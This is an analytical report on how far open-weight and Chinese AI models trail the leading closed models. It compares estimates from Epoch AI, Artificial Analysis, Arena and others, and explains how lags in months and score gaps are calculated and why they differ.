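# How far open-weight and Chinese AI models lag behind the leading closed models

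## What a lag in months means and how it is calculated

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's app or paid interface. The strongest models of the past few years have been closed and made by American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Open-weight models have followed some months behind, and the best of them now mostly come from China.

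Several research groups and two governments have estimated the lag in months. Their 2026 figures range from about two to about nine, partly because they measure different things and call all of them "the lag".

The lag limits how long one developer can keep a capability to itself. If a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers and gives access only to a few vetted customers, the restriction works until someone else publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. After that, anyone with enough hardware has the capability, and nobody can recall the copies. A country that wants to pause development for testing faces the same limit from foreign developers.

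### "Open" and "Chinese" are different groups

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, is both Chinese and open-weight. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* contrasts Moonshot's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer their strongest models only through their own services. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year has to sign a separate agreement.

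Many models are open-weight or Chinese but not both. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a table of models with each one's country and form of access. It lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as a Chinese model that customers can use only through an interface, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American models with downloadable weights. The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are the same only while one model is both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model. That has often been the case, which is probably why people use the two terms interchangeably. If Alibaba keeps its best model closed, Chinese models can be closer to the frontier than open-weight models are, and a strong American open release could put open-weight models closer than Chinese ones.

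### Counting the days

The frontier, for this purpose, is the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between the date a closed model first reached some score and the date an open-weight model matched it. (For the Chinese lag, read "American" and "Chinese".) To say how far behind open-weight models are *today*, take the best open-weight model there is, find the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high, and subtract:

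running lag = today's date − first date a closed model scored at least as high as today's best open-weight model

The lag at release is the same subtraction on the day the open-weight model comes out.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on the index he used, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so its lag at release was 64 days. When Raschka published his figures on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the running lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. So "two months" and "three months" can both be correct for the same model on the same test, depending on whether the lag is measured at release or later.

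The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid interface on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. The lag at release is 64 days using the November date, which is the right one for measuring what anyone can download, and 52 days using the October date, which is better for measuring what a Chinese company can build.

People outside the labs cannot determine the other date in the subtraction, when a closed-model developer first reached a given score. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The count starts when the public can use the closed model, so if a company held a trained model for three months before release, it had the capability for three months longer than the published lag suggests.

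### Putting old and new models on one scale

Calculating a lag requires a score that can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) is bad for this because a test that separates one year's models is so easy for the next year's that they all get nearly everything right. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single score for each model, uses the same theory.

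Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. For AI, it starts with a table of models' benchmark scores in which most cells are empty. Nobody knows in advance how capable any model is or how hard any benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because each depends on the other, the statistician has to estimate both at once, looking for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce the scores in the table. This is possible because some models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. If five models were tested on both A and B and all five did worse on B, then B is probably harder, and the ability estimate for a sixth model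 tested only on B takes that into account.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that ties the quantities together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25 to 72 per cent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. A gain of ten percentage points can therefore reflect very different amounts of progress on different benchmarks, which is a good reason not to measure a lag in raw percentages.

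The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Because the units are arbitrary, a score is not meaningful by itself, and Epoch AI advises interpreting only the differences between models.

How much time those differences represent depends on how fast the frontier advances. In a fit to data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch's earlier estimate, on data to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. For models without that kind of reasoning, the frontier rose by 6 points a year.

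### The sawtooth

Raschka's two dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro show the running lag as it rises. This lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It then drops immediately to the new model's lag at release and starts rising again, so a plot of it over time looks like a sawtooth.

Epoch's dated scores show how sharply the lag can fall when a stronger open-weight model appears. In the first half of July 2026, the best open-weight models scored about 151 to 152 on the ECI. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, dated 18 November 2025, so the running lag had reached 239 days by 15 July. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Epoch dates to 16 July, scored 157.33. The first closed model to score that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, dated 5 March, so the lag fell from 239 days to 133 in one day.

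Kimi K3 caught up with several closed records on the same day. The shortest of these lags was 133 days, or a little over four months, which is the figure someone would get by looking only at release days. The lags behind the older records were longer. For each closed model that set a new ECI record between November 2025 and June 2026, the table below counts the days until an open-weight model matched its score, using Epoch's scores and dates.

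| Closed model that set the record | Date | ECI | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | Kimi K3 | 240 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | Kimi K3 | 217 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | Kimi K3 | 161 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | none by 1 Sept 2026 | 180 days so far |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | none by 1 Sept 2026 | 131 days so far |
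| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | none by 1 Sept 2026 | 84 days so far |

The longest wait, for Gemini 3 Pro's score, is the peak of the sawtooth. That score was just above what the previous open-weight models could do, so nothing matched it until the next big release. In general, the lag at release is the wait for capabilities that the new open-weight model only just reaches. The wait is longest for capabilities just above the previous open-weight model, and it equals the running lag just before the next model arrives. A developer can't tell in advance how long a new capability will stay exclusive, and planning on the lag at release assumes the best case for the followers.

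Kimi K3's lag of 133 days is the time since the frontier passed its score of 157.33. The count starts from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55, so the lag does not mean that Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.4 Pro.

The table uses Epoch's date for Kimi K3, which is the date of its announcement. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the weights came out later that month, so the true waits for downloadable weights are somewhat longer than the table shows. The table also treats Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max as closed, just as Epoch treats Qwen3-Max. Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.55 on 19 May, so counting all Chinese models, open or closed, would shorten the wait for Gemini 3 Pro's score from 240 days to 182.

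### Capabilities that nobody has matched yet

The last three rows show only the number of days so far. Statisticians call such observations censored because the lag has not ended, so each number is a minimum.

Leaving out records that haven't been matched yet biases the average downwards. Of the four records in the table that closed models set in 2026, open-weight models have matched only GPT-5.3 Codex's, after 161 days. An analyst who averaged only the matched records from 2026 would report a lag of 161 days, even though the next record had already gone unmatched for 180. This happens because slow matches enter the average late or never. The bias is strongest for the most recent period, which people usually want to know about, and it can make the lag appear to be shrinking when it isn't.

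Averaging the lag over every day in a period partly accounts for frontier records that open-weight models have not yet matched, because the lag keeps growing until they do. Epoch AI did this for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was "not significantly better". To test this, it refitted the index many times on random redraws of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the frontier model's.

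So the estimated lag changes by two months depending on whether a near tie counts as a match. The stricter rule is closer to the definition above. The looser one is defensible if the aim is to say what can be ruled out statistically, but its 5 per cent threshold is generous and favours the follower. Six months seems to me the better reading of Epoch's data for someone who wants to know how long a capability stays exclusive.

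### From a score gap to months

A score gap is the difference in points or per cent between two models at the same date. On 3 December 2026 the closed frontier on Raschka's index was Claude Fable 5.2 at 368, against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, a gap of 31 points. On a chart with time along the bottom, the gap is the vertical distance between the two lines and the lag is the horizontal distance. When a closed developer releases a better model, the gap widens that day but the lag doesn't change, because the date on which the frontier first passed the open-weight model is still the same. The lag grows by one day on each day without a release, while the gap stays the same.

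Dividing a gap in ECI points by the frontier's yearly rate of gain converts it to a lag in time. When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.15 ECI points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 134 days, compared with 133 days counted directly. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the frontier moves in jumps and the division assumes steady progress. Epoch's average gap for January to May 2026 was 8 points, which is just under seven months at 14 points a year and a bit over six at 15. Both results are much closer to the strict count of six months than to the loose count of four.

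The rate has to come from the right period. At the older pace of 6 points a year, an eight-point gap would be a sixteen-month lag. If the frontier speeds up while the gap stays the same size, the lag shrinks, and people who track only the gap will miss this. Dividing the gap by the rate estimates how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. It doesn't predict when the follower will reach today's frontier, which depends on the follower's own speed.

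A more basic objection to the division is that points on the ECI may not all be the same size. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, because the size of each interval comes from modelling assumptions and nothing guarantees that the step from 150 to 155 is as large as the step from 130 to 135. This is a real problem for score gaps, but a directly counted lag mostly avoids it, because the count uses only the order of the scores, which stretching the scale doesn't change.

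The order can be wrong, however, because ranking models in a single order assumes that capability is roughly one thing. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tests an alternative that scores each model on four separate abilities. If capability has several dimensions, an open-weight model can be level with the frontier on one and far behind on another, and a single lag combines the two results.

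The scores are also uncertain, which a lag stated in days tends to obscure. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the lag at release would be 217 days, and at the top it would be 84. This is a crude check, because it holds the closed models' scores fixed. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index with new data. In its table from the end of May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.75 points above Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that Moonshot released that April. Although neither model had changed, the gap was 10.71 points in the data from 1 September. At 14 points a year, the increase is equivalent to two and a half months.

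## Indices that combine many public benchmarks

Most published estimates of the lag come from indices that combine many benchmark scores into one number per model. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis maintain the indices that almost everyone uses, and other writers calculate lags from their data.

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI put open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model of that summer, came out some 16 months after OpenAI's GPT-4. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months since January 2023. Using data to December 2025, it also found Chinese models seven months behind American ones. That month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, interpreted other groups' data as showing a lag of four to eight months. In May 2026,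 Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for open-weight models.

Lags calculated from Artificial Analysis data vary more. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk, reports that open-weight models have trailed by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) plotted the 23 open-weight models (out of 324) that beat every open-weight model before them. In December, Raschka found that most flagship releases were two to six months behind at release.

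| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2024 report | to 2024 | Matches open-weight models with earlier closed ones | about 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | ECI, averaged over score levels; near ties count as matches | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 points |
| Epoch AI, US and China | 2023 to Dec 2025 | ECI, averaged over days; a score within 1 point counts as a match | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
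| AISI, December 2025 | not specific to one period | Reading of outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 1 Jan to 28 May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days; near ties count as matches | 4 months (6 without near ties); 8 points |
| Conffab, 2026 | since mid-2023 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | roughly 3 to 9 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | to 17 June 2026 | Intelligence Index v4.1 applied to all dates; lag at release | 9.8 months at the widest, 2.2 at the narrowest, 3.4 for the latest model |
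| Raschka, December 2026 | May 2024 to Dec 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index; lag at release | 64 to 175 days for the flagships he lists |

No two of these estimates use the same method, so reading down the last column doesn't give a trend.

### What Epoch's four months measures

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates of the gap in points and in months don't seem to agree. Epoch compares the average gap of 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. That interval slightly overstates how long the gain took, because GPT-5.4 Pro had come within half a point of GPT-5.5 by 5 March, 210 days after GPT-5. But 210 days is still seven months, and converting the 8 points at the frontier's rate of gain gave nearly the same figure. Both are about three months longer than the lag Epoch reports.

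Epoch used them in its statistical test, which counts a near tie as a match. The scores Epoch published with the estimate are enough for a rough reconstruction, because three open-weight models account for the whole period. The table gives two starting dates for each model's lag. The strict count starts when a closed model first scored higher, and the lenient count when one first scored more than three points higher.

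| Best open-weight model | Dates in the lead, 2026 | ECI | Strict count starts with | Lenient count starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 to 26 Jan | 146.46 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan to 19 Apr | 148.22 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr to 28 May | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 |
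| **Average lag over the 148 days** | | | **213 days** | **115 days** |

The strict count gives seven months and the lenient one just under four, which is Epoch's headline figure. As a check, the same three models trail the best closed model by 8.2 points on average, close to Epoch's 8. Epoch reports six months for strict matching, and it isn't clear why this count is a month longer.

The statistical test has much the same effect as adding about three points to the open-weight models' scores. The frontier takes about two and a half months to gain three points, but the test shortens the lag by more than that because the frontier moves in steps. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored 1.78 points less than GPT-5. Under the strict rule it hasn't matched GPT-5, so its lag starts in August. Under the lenient rule it has, so its lag starts 103 days later, with the next big step, Gemini 3 Pro.

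It would be fairer to measure the lag from best-estimate scores, with an interval around the result, than to count every plausible tie as a match. On Epoch's data, that gives a lag of six or seven months. Measurement error is as likely to raise an open-weight model's score as to lower it, so counting every plausible tie makes the lag too short on average. There is still a decent argument for allowing near ties. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026, scored 149.94 against GPT-5's 150.00. A strict count treats GPT-5 as unmatched on that evidence, although a difference of 0.06 points is too small to tell the two models apart.

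Epoch gives two further reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, so the index can't include them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a longer lag, of eight months, using tests that include private ones.

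When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of a model's time horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relation still holds, a model 8 points behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. Epoch described the relation as it stood at launch, so it may have changed since.

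### Why Chinese models look further behind than open-weight ones

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average is twice the 3.5-month lag Epoch had just reported for open-weight models over nearly the same period, although Epoch also says the two gaps are very similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

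Part of the difference again comes from the matching rule. For the Chinese estimate, Epoch counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point. For the open-weight estimate, it counted them as equal if the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the reconstruction above suggests that this kind of test allows a gap of about three points.

The averages are also calculated differently. The Chinese figure averages the lag over days. For the October 2025 figure, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each index level after closed models did, then averaged over the levels. A long wait therefore counts in proportion to the number of points it covers in the October 2025 figure, but in proportion to its duration in the Chinese one. GPT-4 is the main case. The first Chinese model to match it came in May 2024, 14 months after its release, and the very long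 lags in the months before that make up a good part of the Chinese average.

American open-weight models, which count toward the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one, also mattered a lot early on. In July 2023 Stable Beluga 2, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the British company Stability AI had tuned further, scored 116.35 in Epoch's later data. Chinese developers reached that level in November with Yi-34B, which scored 117.40. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch rated it on par with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. For those seven weeks the open-weight lag was zero under Epoch's lenient rule. The Chinese lag was at least four months then, since that was its minimum for the whole period.

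After that, American open-weight models fell behind Chinese ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.34 in December 2024, four points above Llama 3.1 405B, and the best open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 in Epoch's data are Chinese. The open-weight and Chinese lags are therefore nearly the same for January to May 2026. The strict count of 213 days applies roughly to both, and it matches Epoch's long-run Chinese average of seven months. The 2026 claims that open models are four months behind and that China is seven months behind differ almost entirely because of how Epoch counted.

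### Chinese developers that keep their best models closed

Closed Chinese models can't explain why the Chinese lag looked longer than the open-weight lag, since including them can't lengthen the Chinese lag. They could, however, cause the two lags to diverge.

Alibaba is the main example. It publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but has kept its Max line behind a paid interface since at least Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. At first this didn't affect the lag. In Epoch's data to December 2025, the closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released two months earlier, scored 145.26. In spring 2026 Alibaba also offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its interface. That model scored 149.08, slightly above the best open-weight score at the time but still below GPT-5, so the strict Chinese lag didn't change.

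In May 2026 Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba had not released, scored higher than any open-weight model, and it remained the best Chinese model for eight weeks. On 15 July the open-weight lag was 239 days and the Chinese lag was 216. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored higher than both Qwen3.7-Max and the best open-weight model, and the two lags were equal again.

The effect has been at most about three weeks so far. It would be greater if Moonshot or DeepSeek also stopped publishing their strongest models, and an estimate of the Chinese lag would then be a poor guide to how long a capability stays out of general circulation.

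### Two indices from one publisher

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index and a Progress Index, and they can give different lags for the same model.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the tests that Artificial Analysis considers most useful at the time, so its make-up keeps changing. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions for 2026. The November version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Five of the tests are new since the January version, and the other four are harder or corrected versions of January tests. The Artificial Analysis Progress Index is meant to keep one scale throughout.

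A new version of an index can double the gap it shows between closed and open-weight models. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed the best closed model, GPT-5.5, at 60 and the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54. In June the company moved its index to version 4.1. The same models, at the same settings, then scored as follows (Artificial Analysis, 2026):

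| Model | Score on 30 April | Score on v4.1, 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Kimi K2.6 went from 6 points behind GPT-5.5 to 12 points behind, although neither model changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 on 9 June, but its score later dropped to 60, about the same loss as GPT-5.5's.

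Version 4.1 raised the weight of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, from 25 to 34 per cent of the index, and cut that of general knowledge from 25 to 18 per cent. Artificial Analysis also replaced its tests of customer-service conversations and computer-terminal work with newer ones, and dropped a test of following instructions. The open-weight models may have been weaker at long tasks all along, with the older tests too easy to show it. Or their developers may have trained with the old tests in mind and not yet adjusted to the new ones. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but a real weakness would be more worrying for people who want to use these models for long tasks.

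The weights given to each category can alone move a score by several points. Raschka (2026) breaks down the 26.0 that Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, got on version 5.0 of the index: 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Moving ten percentage points of weight from science to knowledge work would raise its total by 2.8 points. The choice of graders may also matter. In the largest knowledge-work test, which makes up 15 per cent of the index, a panel of three AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judges much of the work. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models, but it is unknown whether the lack of a judge from an open-weight developer lowers open-weight models' scores.

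The two indices can give very different lags for the same model, as Kimi K3 shows. In mid-July it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The first closed model to reach 57 was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Kimi K3 was announced 37 days later, on 16 July, and the lag would have been 52 days even if Moonshot had waited until 31 July to publish the weights. On the Progress Index, Raschka found a lag of 95 days. The strict count on Epoch's scores is 133 days.

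Kimi K3's good score on the Intelligence Index also fell in a later version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* uses that version and lists Kimi K3 at 44 and Claude Opus 5 at 51. Kimi K3's score fell 13 points because of the new tests. The gap between the two models is wider than Kimi K3's gap to the leader in July, but the change is harder to interpret because a different model led then.

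The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a regular cycle in which the score gap shrinks as benchmarks become too easy, then reopens when the field adopts harder ones. When GPT-4 was new, it led Llama 2 70B by 35.8 points on the benchmarks of the day. After OpenAI's o1, the field moved to harder benchmarks, on which o1 initially led DeepSeek-R1 by 12.1 points. The gap almost has to shrink within one generation of tests, because the best closed models have no room to improve once they get nearly everything right, while the models behind them do. A trend in the score gap over a year or so may therefore reflect the age of the tests more than the distance between the models.

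The Progress Index is the better choice for a series over several years, partly because Artificial Analysis rarely runs its newest Intelligence Index on old models. Of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had an Artificial Analysis page at the start of November 2026, only 15 had a score on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The chart by yaroslavvb makes the strongest case for a shrinking lag. The lag at release peaks at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, falls to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and stands at 3.4 months for the last model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post by a software vendor, fitted a line to the lag on the same index and extended it to zero, which it reached on the date in the title. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured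 a running lag of 93 days for the best open-weight model.

The chart's peak is its least reliable part. yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of the index for every model, old and new, which keeps the tests constant. But those tests are built for the models of 2026, and models from 2023 and 2024 get so little right on them that a few questions can change their order. He says the ranking near the floor is noisy, and he left out one small model, Solar Mini, because the index placed it above several that were clearly better at the time. On this index DeepSeek-V3 is only level with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, which makes its lag about 297 days. On Epoch's scores from October 2025 it beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and the earliest closed models ahead of it are OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from 12 September 2024, which makes its lag 105 days. The two estimates differ by more than six months,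 about as much as the chart's whole decline from 9.8 months to 3.4.

A fairer test uses lags at release on the ECI and the Progress Index. The first column of numbers below comes from a strict count on Epoch's published scores, and the second comes from Raschka.

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on Epoch's scores | Lag on the Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | | 71 days |
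| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 105 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | | 130 days |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | July 2025 | 100 days | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 229 days | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 173 days | |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 153 days | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 133 days | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | | 64 days |

The lag is much shorter than in early 2024, but since the summer of 2024 it has risen and fallen without a lasting trend. In the spring of that year, open-weight models had taken 14 months to match GPT-4, but by the summer Llama 3.1 405B came out only 71 days behind. The lag stayed at roughly three to four months for the next year, then grew in the second half of 2025 because closed developers kept improving while open-weight models stalled. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than a point higher than the Qwen3 model from July, and in December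 Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. During 2026 the lag fell again with each leading release, reaching 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B's lag more than two years earlier.

Epoch AI called the four-month lag it found for early 2026 slightly larger than the three-month lag it had found the previous October. This isn't good evidence that the lag grew, because the October estimate is an average over score levels and the newer one, from May, is an average over days. The October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months also includes four.

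Missing scores can also distort the recent end of any such series. In October 2025 the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May version of DeepSeek-R1. Based on those data alone, the running lag at the end of that month was about ten and a half months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because it lacked enough results for newer models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gap did turn out to be smaller, but because of Qwen3-235B, which had been out since July and scored 145.81 once Epoch had enough results for it. Including it cuts the lag at the end of October to six and a half months. gpt-oss-120b later scored below DeepSeek-R1, so it did not affect the lag.

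Late scores had therefore made the lag look four months too long, and the choice between Epoch's strict and lenient rules shifts it by another two or three. A change of a month or two between estimates is too small to be meaningful given errors of that size. The fall from 14 months to about two and a half is too large for such errors to explain. The swings since then are about the same size as the errors, but I still put some weight on the decline during 2026, because the lag fell on both indices and the strict count on Epoch's scores applies the same rule throughout.

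But it rests on one company, Moonshot, which made all four of the 2026 models in the table. Other Chinese developers weren't far behind Moonshot in the spring, when Xiaomi tied with Kimi K2.6 on the Intelligence Index. By December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, nearly three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

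## Leaderboards that report the gap in per cent

Much of the press coverage gives the gap in per cent instead of months. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) passed this on as China having nearly closed its gap to the US. In October, Mint reported an estimate of 3 per cent by Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, which had found 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Some writers have gone from small gaps to short times. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new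 releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. (Alibaba owns the newspaper he writes for, the South China Morning Post.)

A lead of 2.7 per cent doesn't conflict with the seven-month lag that Epoch found between American and Chinese models, because the percentage measures a difference in scores, not time.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Stanford's figures come from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site pairs models of similar strength more often, because close contests need the most votes to settle.

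Counting wins would be unfair to a model that met strong opponents. Arena therefore finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, much as Epoch does with benchmark scores. Arena first used Elo, the chess system that updates a player's rating after every game, but switched to the related Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, explains in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that recent chess games should count for more because players' skill changes, but most models stay the same after release, so every vote can count equally. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

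In either system, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the chess scale, with R for rating, the formula is:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Under the Elo formula, a 39-point lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 0.556. Claude should therefore win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two, counting each tie as half a win. If 30 of those votes were ties, Claude would win 41 and the Chinese model 29.

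The table applies the formula to the other gaps that Stanford HAI reports.

| Date | Comparison | Best follower | Gap in points | Gap in per cent | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | closed v open-weight | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 15.2 | 73% |
| August 2024 | closed v open-weight | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 0.5 | 51% |
| February 2025 | US v China | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 0.4 | 51% |
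| March 2026 | US v China | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 | 2.7 | 56% |
| March 2026 | closed v open-weight | GLM-5 | 49 | 3.4 | 57% |

In 2023 voters preferred the best closed model in nearly three out of four contests, and now they prefer it in a little over half, so Stanford's phrase "effectively closed" fairly describes how people vote. The same rows show that the open-weight gap has grown since August 2024, as Stanford HAI points out. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview must be a closed model, since the best open-weight model in the report is the lower-rated GLM-5. By March, therefore, the Chinese gap on Arena was smaller than the open-weight gap.

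### Why a few per cent can't be read as months

A percentage gap makes sense only on a scale with a natural zero, and Arena's scale doesn't have one. Chiang and colleagues note that adding the same number to every rating leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that only differences between ratings are meaningful. If Arena took 1,000 points off every model, Claude would have 503 and Dola-Seed 464. The gap would be 8.4 per cent, but voters would still prefer Claude 56 times in 100.

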